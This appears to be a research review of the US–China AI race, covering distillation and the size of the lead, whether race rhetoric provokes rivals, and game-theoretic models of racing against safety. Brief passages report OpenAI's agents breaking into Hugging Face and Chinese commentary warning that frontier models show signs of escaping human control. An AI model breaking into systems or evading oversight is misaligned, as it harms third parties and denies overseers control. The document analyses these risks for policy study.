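China could keep up in the past partly because the gap in computing power hadn't grown much. Epoch AI thinks that gap may grow now, as American companies build data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and Chinese companies struggle to get chips. It thinks the gap between the two countries' models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap may be "actually widening".

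Extra chips don't speed up research in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. Chinese developers would have to copy a lot each year to make up for that difference in speed.

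Companies can also stop rivals from distilling their best models by keeping them in-house or limiting who can use them. Rivals might still hear that a new technique works, or hire someone who knows how to use it, but they couldn't query the model millions of times to train their own. A company that depends on sales can't restrict everything it builds for long, but a model that speeds up its research is valuable even if no customer uses it.

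*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published by the independent evaluator METR on 5 November 2026, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. If only companies with the strongest models get this help, the leader will pull away. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers, so it evidently believes that competitors would copy some of what it knows.

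METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so we can't tell from the estimate whether Anthropic's lead has grown. OpenAI and Google also have strong models to help with their research, and Chinese developers can use American models while they have access.

If Anthropic is pulling away, Epoch's method would take some time to show it. Suppose a rival is seven months behind when the leader doubles its speed, and the rival's speed stays the same. Six months later, the rival reaches the level the leader had reached seven months earlier, just before the speed-up, so the measured gap is still seven months. But the leader has now made a year's worth of progress at the old speed, and the rival would need thirteen months to reach the leader's current level. Amodei dates the acceleration to about the summer of 2026, so even a large change in the real lead might not appear in this measure until 2027.

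### The gap if the leader slowed down

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that to judge whether America can safely slow down, the useful figure is what the gap would become if it did, not the current gap that people usually cite. They divide China's abilities into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part derived from America, which comes from smuggled chips, distillation, spying, returning researchers, training tasks bought from American suppliers, and help from American models. They would concentrate on distillation, because it plausibly matters a great deal and is relatively easy to reduce.

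A leader that stopped would lose a seven-month lead in seven months if its rival continued at full speed. If half of the rival's speed depended on new American advances, the lead would last fourteen months. If four-fifths of it did, the lead would last almost three years. mtslive suggests that if Chinese progress follows American progress closely enough, slowing American models might slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty.

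That arithmetic favours the leader too much in one respect. When America stopped, China would still have seven months of American advances left to copy. Its developers could keep progressing at nearly their usual speed by distilling the last public American models, studying the papers and hiring the researchers. They would slow down only as they got close to the American level and had to make discoveries of their own. So America could lose most of its lead over China quite quickly during a pause, even if China then had great difficulty getting in front. This matters much more to a country that needs a seven-month margin than to one that only wants to avoid being overtaken. America could protect more of the margin by keeping its newest models in-house and securing them before it paused.

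If Chinese companies advance mainly by copying American ones, the argument for racing is weaker, because speeding up adds little to America's lead and slowing down is less likely to put China in front. If China's progress is mostly homegrown, speeding up lengthens America's lead, but slowing down is more dangerous. It is hard to argue both that Chinese companies depend on copying and that they would overtake American ones if America slowed down, unless they could soon advance without it.

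This argument applies much less to a single American company. Anthropic's American competitors have their own chips, researchers and frontier models, so they would depend far less on its advances than a Chinese company does. That is why tilmanr and Schaeffer, who want more time for safety work, propose that American companies slow down together even if China won't agree to.

### Data that would settle the matter

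mtslive asks for the most useful missing number, the proportion of each foreign model's ability that depends on public American models. Researchers could estimate distillation's contribution by training two copies of the same open model, one with distilled answers and one without, and testing both on private questions. They would have to repeat this at several sizes, since a result for a small model might not hold for one as large as K3.

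The current crackdown on distillation will provide some evidence too. If American companies shut out the fake accounts and Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, the distillation probably mattered. But Ahmed notes that export controls are putting pressure on Chinese developers at the same time. To tell the two effects apart, researchers would need to know how many chips each developer had and where it got them, which smugglers and their customers have good reason to hide.

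To measure the gap between the leader and the follower, government testers would need access to unreleased models, the dates when developers finished them, and private tests that nobody had trained for. AISI and CAISI already run some private tests. The testers would also need to estimate how long the follower would take to reach the leader's present level, because measuring how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level can miss a sudden acceleration.

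Finally, researchers could test whether rivals match the advances a company has released much faster than those it has kept secret. If so, rivals are learning from the products, and a leader could keep more of its lead by releasing less. If rivals match both equally fast, they are either making the discoveries themselves or stealing them, and keeping models off the market would do little to preserve the lead.

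## Does talk of winning make rivals speed up?

Rivals can also speed up because the leader has frightened them, even if they copy nothing. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) explains how talk of winning might do this. American AI companies aim their warnings about China at Washington, but Chinese leaders can hear them too. If those leaders come to believe that whoever falls behind in AI will be at the winner's mercy forever, they have to catch up or stop the leader. Americans then treat China's efforts as proof that the warnings were right.

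Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, also thinks talk of a race could start one. Rendall and colleagues quote him describing the idea that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

For talk of winning to backfire, four things have to happen:

1. Leaders in government or industry announce a race.
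2. Their rivals hear this and believe it.
3. The rivals change their budgets or plans because of it.
4. The lead shrinks, or the danger grows.

Americans have announced an AI race, and people in China have heard them, but it is much harder to show that China has changed its plans as a result.

### How the race story spread

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The first statement to alarm a rival therefore came from China. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu describes what followed in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim.

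Technology companies have used the fear of falling behind China to their advantage. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting work on facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

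Companies also cited competition with China to oppose regulation. SB 1047 was a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing the bill on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It gave beating China as a reason to build data centres faster and to relax copyright rules on training data.

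Liu and the other researchers rely on advertisements, congressional testimony, company submissions, lobbying campaigns and press reports. These sources are good evidence of what companies said and what they wanted in return, but weaker evidence of influence. Palantir and Scale AI won large Pentagon contracts in the years when they were warning about China, but the Pentagon might have bought their products anyway. Records of American lobbying also can't show what anybody in Beijing believed.

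Other researchers have found the same story in official settings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies are promoting the country's values and interests, as a recurring theme in congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024. In a document for a House hearing, AI Now Institute (2025) wrote that race talk had grown from "a sporadic talking point" into an established position backed by laws and joint projects. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* quotes David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, predicting that China would win if America burdened itself with unnecessary regulations.

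Scholars disagree about how much stories about a rival matter. Many realists, who explain foreign policy by the balance of power, think America was bound to turn against China as China grew stronger. If they are right, gentler language would change little. Ducci and Lee argue instead that the stories Americans told about China shaped the technology conflict.

Americans also mean different things by winning. Many officials in the Biden administration wanted to reach AGI before China did. Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology. Anthropic used the race to argue for stricter chip controls, while Nvidia argued that America wins by selling its chips abroad. A Chinese official could therefore interpret talk of winning as a threat of military domination or as a plan to sell American technology, and would have much less reason to panic about the second.

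### What reaches Chinese readers

Chinese media pick up American writing about AI quickly. OpenAI's chief scientist published an essay in September 2026 about AI slipping out of human control, and 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) covered it at length four days later. 余 (2026), in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, a column on a large Chinese finance site, summarises Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, including its account of countries competing over AI. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), warnings from Anthropic's researchers about human extinction also drew attention in China. So Chinese readers hear both that America intends to win and that AI might escape everyone's control.

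Rivals may hear talk of winning without believing it. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in 2025, Paul Triolo wrote that officials in Beijing certainly knew the theory that the first country with AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, but had probably not thought through its implications. This is one analyst's impression, but it fits with other reporting. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China that even after ChatGPT, most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, which would have given them little reason to fear losing a race to it.

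Chinese observers can also judge America by its conduct. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) illustrates the American government's approach to AI with a 500-billion-dollar computing project, talks about giving the state a stake of around 5 percent in leading AI companies, and reports that the American military used AI to select targets in Iran. A Chinese planner who read these examples but none of the speeches might still conclude that America was racing.

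### What China has planned and paid for

China's national plans show little sign that talk of winning has pushed it into a race for AGI. Liu finds no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy. The government mainly wants to spread AI through existing industries, to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu reads this as too cautious to commit the state to any particular approach. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a widely useful technology, like electricity, more than a single machine that is smarter than everyone.

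A state that wanted to build AGI itself would need to gather scarce chips in one place, and Transformer reports no concerted effort by the Chinese government to do so. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about 2 billion dollars in total, while Microsoft alone had put 13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are racing in other ways, by making AI cheaper, getting more people to use it and building it into physical products. He attributes this partly to the limits they face. The lack of a Chinese AGI programme may therefore reflect a shortage of chips and money as well as a lack of interest, and China might behave differently without that shortage.

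These sources aren't fully independent of each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh worked on both the April paper and the article with Loke, and Rendall and colleagues cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's work when they conclude that China isn't visibly racing. But outside specialists such as Chan and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment give similar accounts of China's priorities.

The timing counts against a strong effect so far. The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan in the summer of 2025 by saying America was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The cautious sentence in China's Five-Year Plan came out the following March, nine years after the race story began. Public plans can't rule out a secret programme, and a government may need longer than eight months to change course. Still, the prediction that race talk would quickly produce a Chinese crash programme was wrong.

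Ó hÉigeartaigh's two claims are in slight tension, because stronger evidence that China has ignored years of race talk gives us less reason to think that more of it will start a race. Both can be true if the talk frightens people only once AI is powerful enough for them to believe it, but then much of the fear would come from the AI itself.

### Signs of growing interest in 2026

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. Companies can have these ambitions without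 a national race, and one that automates its own research can be dangerous whether or not the state told it to.

Officials are paying more attention too. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes that Beijing's AI safety framework warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. The strongest statement came in November 2026 from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that AI might develop unexpected goals during an intelligence explosion and even threaten human survival, and that no country could handle such risks alone.

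Sheehan, whom jacquesthibs cites, calls this passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The passage may not be a change of policy. Some readers could take it as the journal's own view, and the essay doesn't call for AI development to slow down. But 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the passage on the journal's website eleven days later, so the editors were evidently comfortable with it.

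The *Qiushi* essay suggests that Chinese interest in superintelligence doesn't always mean China is joining the race, though people sometimes treat it that way. Chinese officials have a reason to hurry if they think superintelligence would let America rule the world, but a reason to want limits if they think it might kill everybody. Many American advocates of racing make both claims, so it matters which one Chinese officials believe.

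The official worry about losing control also has an obvious source besides race talk. In July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026) discussed the attack on the same website as evidence that AI might really escape control. The commentary blamed America's market-led approach for the inadequate attention to safety.

### What Chinese accounts say about American language

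The best-known Chinese reaction comes from the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, which coincided with the release of the American AI Action Plan. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a meeting there and told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained about the plan's opening line on global dominance. The participant said the line made life very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

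This remark comes from one unnamed person and was reported by an American who dislikes the race story, but it is useful because it describes a way talk can do harm that doesn't depend on budgets. If Americans say they are racing to dominate, a Chinese official who proposes slowing down for safety looks naive. But the people arguing for safety hadn't lost. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced an AI governance plan that called for AI to be safe and controllable, and *Qiushi* published its warning the next year.

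Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the language of a race makes speed the priority, makes information-sharing politically sensitive, and leads each government to read the other's precautions as hostile moves. Xiao is especially worried about accidents. If an AI system fails during a period of deep mistrust, the other side may take the failure for an attack, and the system may act too fast for anyone to check. Xiao's reasoning about incentives is plausible, but Xiao doesn't identify a Chinese decision that American talk of a race changed.

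The *Qiushi* essay also blames "geopolitical narratives", but it is more specific about American actions, citing repeated rounds of export controls and exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations. It says these have eroded trust between the great powers and held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Although a party journal has every reason to blame Washington, neither this essay nor the other two accounts say that China is building AGI faster because of what Americans said. All three complain instead that cooperation and caution have become harder.

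### More danger without a faster rival

Talk of winning can increase the danger even if it affects only Americans. When President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, David Sacks said DeepSeek's R1 showed that Trump was right, because the order had held back American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. DeepSeek released R1 the same day Trump revoked the order, so the model can hardly have caused the decision, but it gave Sacks an argument for it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke go further and say that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use China to justify it.

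Talk of winning has also made cooperation riskier for American politicians. Conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing with two Chinese scientists to call for international AI regulation. But diplomacy is still possible. In November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, though jacquesthibs notes that China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

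Whether talk of winning shrinks America's lead depends on how much it speeds up each country. Suppose it wins American developers enough money and political support to bring their progress forward by three months. If it frightens China into moving one month faster, the American lead grows by two months. If China moves four months faster, the lead shrinks by one, though a speedup that large might be hard if China is short of chips. In both cases, both countries reach dangerous AI sooner. The talk could therefore widen America's lead, as its advocates want, and still leave less time for safety work.

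### Chips, products and money

Werner's own examples of Chinese reactions suggest a cause other than talk of winning. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. Both moves came after America's sweeping chip controls of October 2022, and Werner presents them as retaliation for American restrictions. But the controls don't fully explain the fund, since it was China's third such fund in a decade.

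Several other writers think controls have driven China's response. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) links them to China's turn to models that need less computing power. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the chip restrictions were at least as likely to spur Chinese innovation as to contain it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls and Chinese countermeasures make each other harsher. Triolo says in The Cairo Review that the arms race now looks like a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the Chinese efforts he mentions include Huawei's attempt to rebuild the chip supply chain. A company that can't buy foreign chips would try to make its own even without American talk of a race.

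Chinese developers may also be reacting to American products. OpenAI's release of a reasoning model was enough to show DeepSeek that such models were worth building, even without speeches from Washington. Success at home matters too. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say the Chinese government redoubled its efforts to spread AI through the economy after Zhipu and DeepSeek produced models that matched Western ones.

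Talk of winning still matters, because the race story helped produce the chip controls. According to Liu, the Biden administration restricted chips partly because officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. So the talk may have provoked China by persuading Washington to act, even if nobody in Beijing paid attention to it. An advocate who campaigns for chip controls has to count China's reaction to them among the campaign's downsides.

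That also limits what advocates could achieve with gentler words. They could argue for the same controls without promising domination, which might help people like the participant in Shanghai, but China would still lose the chips. The gentler argument might also fail in Congress. Werner thinks rivalry with China is almost the only argument that wins support from both American parties.

### Telling the causes apart

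Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| Main cause | When China would change course | What China would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| American talk of winning | After speeches and strategy papers, even without new controls or models | Start a state AGI programme and centralise computing power |
| Chip controls | After new export rules | Fund chipmaking, restrict mineral exports and build models that need fewer chips |
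| Released models | After important launches | Build similar models, mostly in private companies |
| Commercial success | After Chinese products do well | Promote AI throughout the economy |

Most of what China has visibly done looks like a response to chip controls, foreign models or its own successes. That isn't conclusive, because a government frightened by American speeches might also start by funding chips, which it lacks most. The timing of China's actions would be more informative.

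Talk of winning and chip controls have usually increased together, which makes their effects hard to separate, but they have recently diverged. The Trump administration kept talking about dominance while repeatedly loosening the controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If the controls were the main cause of Chinese spending on homegrown chips, that spending should then have become somewhat less urgent. If it continued unchanged, the talk might be responsible, but so might a reasonable suspicion that Washington would tighten the controls again.

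Researchers may soon be able to study what happens when American leaders talk less about winning. American company heads began calling for slower progress in September 2026, and the American and Chinese presidents are now discussing guardrails. If American leaders tone down such talk over the next year but keep the remaining chip controls, researchers can see whether Chinese officials become more willing to discuss limits. The researchers would have to account for new models and accidents, which could change minds in Beijing regardless of what Americans say.

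Researchers could also study how Chinese officials and company heads argue for larger budgets. If they quote American speeches and strategy papers, talk of winning is probably having an effect, but if they point to export rules or the latest Claude model, it probably isn't the main cause. Public speeches and policy journals would be a start, though officials may publicly blame America for things they wanted to do anyway. Internal budget papers would be much better evidence, but a state AGI programme would give Beijing an even stronger reason to keep them secret.

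## Do races favour the careless? What the models show

A race can make developers careless even if rivals copy nothing and ignore all talk of winning. Researchers have used game theory to study how this happens, working out what each player would do given what it expects the others to do. Their models are far too simple to predict how OpenAI or the Chinese government will behave. But the researchers have to state their assumptions, so readers can see which assumptions lead to which conclusions.

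### Trading safety for speed

Several of these models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

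Every team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

In these units, a lead of 0.2 equals two months if full precautions would delay a project by ten months.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With an enmity of 0.4 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

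| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 52% | 68% |
| Everyone's | 35% | 60% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together. More enmity never makes the race safer. If two teams know each other's capabilities, raising their enmity from 0.4 to 0.8 increases the chance of disaster from 35 to 59 percent.

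Teams are safest when they don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win them the race. In the table, knowing every team's capability is safer than knowing only your own. The reverse is true if capabilities range from 0 to 5, so that talent counts for more than corner-cutting. Two teams then have an 8 percent chance of disaster when they know every team's capability and 3 percent when each knows only its own. Under those conditions, adding teams that know only their own capability makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks when they can't see their rivals, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

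### A longer lead and more enmity can cancel out

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. Overtaking is worth about *s* − *D* to the trailing team, since that is its chance of a safe success. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). So the trailing team will overtake if

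*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as *D*/*e* or 1, whichever is lower. Armstrong and colleagues give this result. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5. The trailing team could overtake with a safety level just under 0.3, but that would be worth about 0.3 to it, no more than letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also derives the trailing team's choice, and its formula gives 0.3 too.

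The leader's safety here depends only on the ratio of the lead, *D*, to enmity, *e*. A campaign that doubles the lead to 0.4 but also doubles enmity to 0.8 leaves safety unchanged at 0.5. If talk of winning makes rivals more hostile, as its critics fear, a campaign for a longer lead makes the leader safer only when it raises *D* by a larger proportion than *e*.

The trailing team in this model is also quite sensible. It could choose a safety level below 0.3, which would force the leader to lower its own, but it doesn't because it would regret winning with so little safety. A team that didn't believe in the danger would not have this reason to hold back.

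### A rival that sees no danger

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team understands the risk. This reference extends their model by adding a rival that doesn't.

If the trailing team chooses zero safety whatever anyone else does, its score is its full capability. A leader who is 0.2 ahead then has to lower its safety from 0.5 to just below 0.2 to win, which makes the chance of disaster about 80 percent. If the leader stays at 0.5, the careless team wins and disaster is certain, so a leader who cares only about avoiding disaster should lower its safety.

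| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety if the rival weighs the danger | Leader's safety if the rival ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Enmity makes no difference in the last column, because the careless rival isn't weighing anything. So the campaign that doubles both lead and enmity doubles the leader's safety against a careless rival, though it gains nothing against a sensible one. This is the model's best argument for backing a careful leader. But persuading the rival that the danger is real would do more, raising the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.5 without lengthening the lead.

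A race can favour carelessness by leading careful teams to take fewer precautions, as it does here, or by letting a careless team win. Suppose two teams draw their capabilities from the same range, 0 to 1, and one keeps to a safety level of 0.5 while the other takes no precautions. The careful team wins only if its capability is more than 0.5 higher, which happens one time in eight. If it reduces its precautions just enough to win whenever it is more capable, it wins half the time, but the chance of disaster is still 83 percent, compared with 35 percent for two sensible teams with an enmity of 0.4.

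These numbers depend on how much speed a team can gain by being careless. If capabilities range from 0 to 5, the team that insists on a safety level of 0.5 wins about 40 percent of the time. If the careless team is more capable, the careful team can't catch it even by dropping every precaution. If a lead later passes to a careless actor, whoever lengthened that lead has made the actor harder to overtake.

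*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a milder form of carelessness, in which players disagree about how much safety costs. A player who believes that a small investment will prevent a disaster may sincerely want to be safe and still spend too little.

### When the better team can lose

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues give the weaker of two states some chance of winning. The race's *decisiveness* is their term for how reliably the better performer wins. They keep the other main assumptions, including that each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount and that both states agree on the danger.

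They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. If luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. Once success looked likely, the American government spent heavily and pressed on despite one physicist's fear that a test could ignite the atmosphere.

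Decisiveness also affects whether knowing a rival's capabilities makes a race safer. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities until decisiveness reaches about 6, the level at which a state that performs 0.2 better wins 77 percent of the time. Above that level, secrecy is safer. Knowing the gap helps when a trailing state learns that racing is futile, but does harm when two states learn that they are nearly level. The United States rushed to build long-range missiles in the late 1950s because it thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, but by 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

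Luck helps less against a careless rival. In a race with a decisiveness of 6 against the rival from the extension above, a leader who is 0.2 ahead does best by choosing a safety level of about 0.27. This is slightly more careful than before, but the leader now wins only 39 percent of the time, and the chance of a safe outcome falls from 20 percent to 11 percent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider states that care less about a disaster. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety when it faces an autocracy than when it faces another democracy. This supports the idea that carelessness spreads, but they assume that autocracies care less. They base this assumption on evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war, not on evidence about AI development.

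The same paper describes an earlier model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues, in which a large gap between competitors makes a race safer if enmity is low but more dangerous if it is high. A hostile laggard that can't win carefully may gamble on safety. This complicates the case for a clear leader, since people often want one because they regard the rival as an enemy.

### Whether to race at all

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models whether two countries will race, rather than how careful they will be if they do. Each country chooses normal or accelerated development. The model assumes that one of them will build AGI, which is worth *A* to the country that builds it and *B* to the other. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that develops normally while its rival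 accelerates still has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first.

The result depends on whether a country's expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), is greater than the danger, *c*. If AGI is worth 100 to the winner and 40 to the loser, and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 12. With a danger of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. With a danger of 15, they are in a trust dilemma, and each holds back if it expects the other to.

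In this model, a country should always accelerate if its rival does. This follows from the assumption that the full danger arrives as soon as one country accelerates, so the second adds nothing to it. That assumption deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. In the example, if a second racer raised the danger by more than 12, holding back would be better even against a rival certain to race. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption among those they would like to relax. They also assume that both countries see the danger the same way. If one thinks there is none, it accelerates, and then the other does too, however great it thinks the danger is.

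In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier when normal development has a higher payoff in the meantime and AGI seems far off. With a danger of 10, accelerating alone is worth 2 more than holding back when AGI arrives. To make up for this, normal development needs to be worth only 0.22 more per round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, but 2 more if the chance is 50 percent. So an agreement that holds while AGI is distant may fail as AGI gets close.

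Fear of disaster doesn't necessarily stop anyone from racing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two equal players who each want to launch before the other. A disaster would hurt both equally whoever caused it, so it affects whether AGI is worth building but not whether it is better to go first or second. As *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains, this leaves a range, which Tan calls the "suicide region", where both players race even though they expect to lose by it. The result assumes the players are equally dangerous. If one were much safer, as backers of a careful leader believe, it would matter a great deal who went first.

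Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find something similar for companies. In their model, companies race for AGI when the market is large enough, even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies also shifts resources from safety to speed. That supports merging projects, as long as a merger doesn't attract more money or alarm a rival abroad.

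### When the leader should pause

In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues published a model of two states that choose between racing and pausing. A state that races accepts a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI if it wins, while pausing carries no such risk for the state that pauses. Their choices depend on the gap in capability, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about the technology, and the harm *C* from losing control, measured against the value of a safe win. Unlike the 2013 model, this one allows a disaster to be much worse than defeat.

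The paper's formulas show how much a lead changes each state's willingness to pause. Suppose the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 in the paper's units). If the states are level, each will pause if the other does once *C* is above 1.6, and will pause whatever the other does once *C* is above 8.9. If one state has a lead of 0.2, it will pause even if its rival races once *C* is above 1.4, whereas the laggard will race against a paused leader unless *C* is above 3.6.

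Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard doesn't, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". On these numbers, a leader can be right to pause alone. Its chance of winning falls from 88 percent to 62, but the chance of disaster falls from 15 percent to less than 6, because the leader will probably still win and will do so safely.

The model understates how much a state loses by stopping, though. A pause reduces the state's capability by a fixed amount, and the state can still win. In reality, a state that stopped for long enough would lose its lead entirely. The model also assumes that the racing laggard is fairly careful, with an 85 percent chance of keeping control. A leader would have less reason to give up some of its lead to a rival with no safeguards, like the one in the extension above.

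*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is closer to the current debate about pacing. Two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger begins when the better firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, and grows or stays constant as the gap widens. If the danger is low enough, the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer stable. In between, they might pace themselves or race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

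Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own progress and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and the risk of disaster is constant once AI is ahead of safety. If safety research advances half as fast as AI can, firms can sustain pacing when that risk is at least 0.5 per unit of time. If it advances nine-tenths as fast, a risk of 0.1 is enough.

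Two details weaken the case for building a lead now and using it later. In the strategy that sustains pacing, the leader waits while the follower catches up, so it gives up its lead. And if AI is already too far ahead of safety research, the leader doesn't wait at all, because it would lose growth by stopping and its existing AI would stay dangerous for a long time anyway. Pacing therefore has to start before the gap is that large.

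Secrecy also makes pacing harder in this model. A firm has more to gain by cheating if it can pull ahead with an internal AI system before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, by contrast, ignorance is safest because teams choose once and can use information only to compete. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use information to check on each other.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm's rival may be one that never stops. If each firm has little trust that the other is rational, both race until disaster. In the paper's illustrative example, where a firm takes two units of time on average to notice that its rival has stopped, this happens in every equilibrium only if the chance of a rational rival is below about 9 percent. The threshold is this low partly because the risk of disaster in the example is very high, which makes stopping worthwhile even if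 there is only a small chance that the rival will stop too. A firm that suspects its rival is reckless may therefore still do best by stopping. Better monitoring can backfire, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and see before stopping itself.

### What the models leave out

**Copying.** In the 2013 model, a leader keeps everything it gains. Suppose instead that a rival copies 80 percent of a gain that would have doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4. The lead then grows only to 0.24, and a rise in enmity from 0.4 to 0.48 is enough to leave the leader no safer than before. RAND's study mentions the advantages of coming second but doesn't include them.

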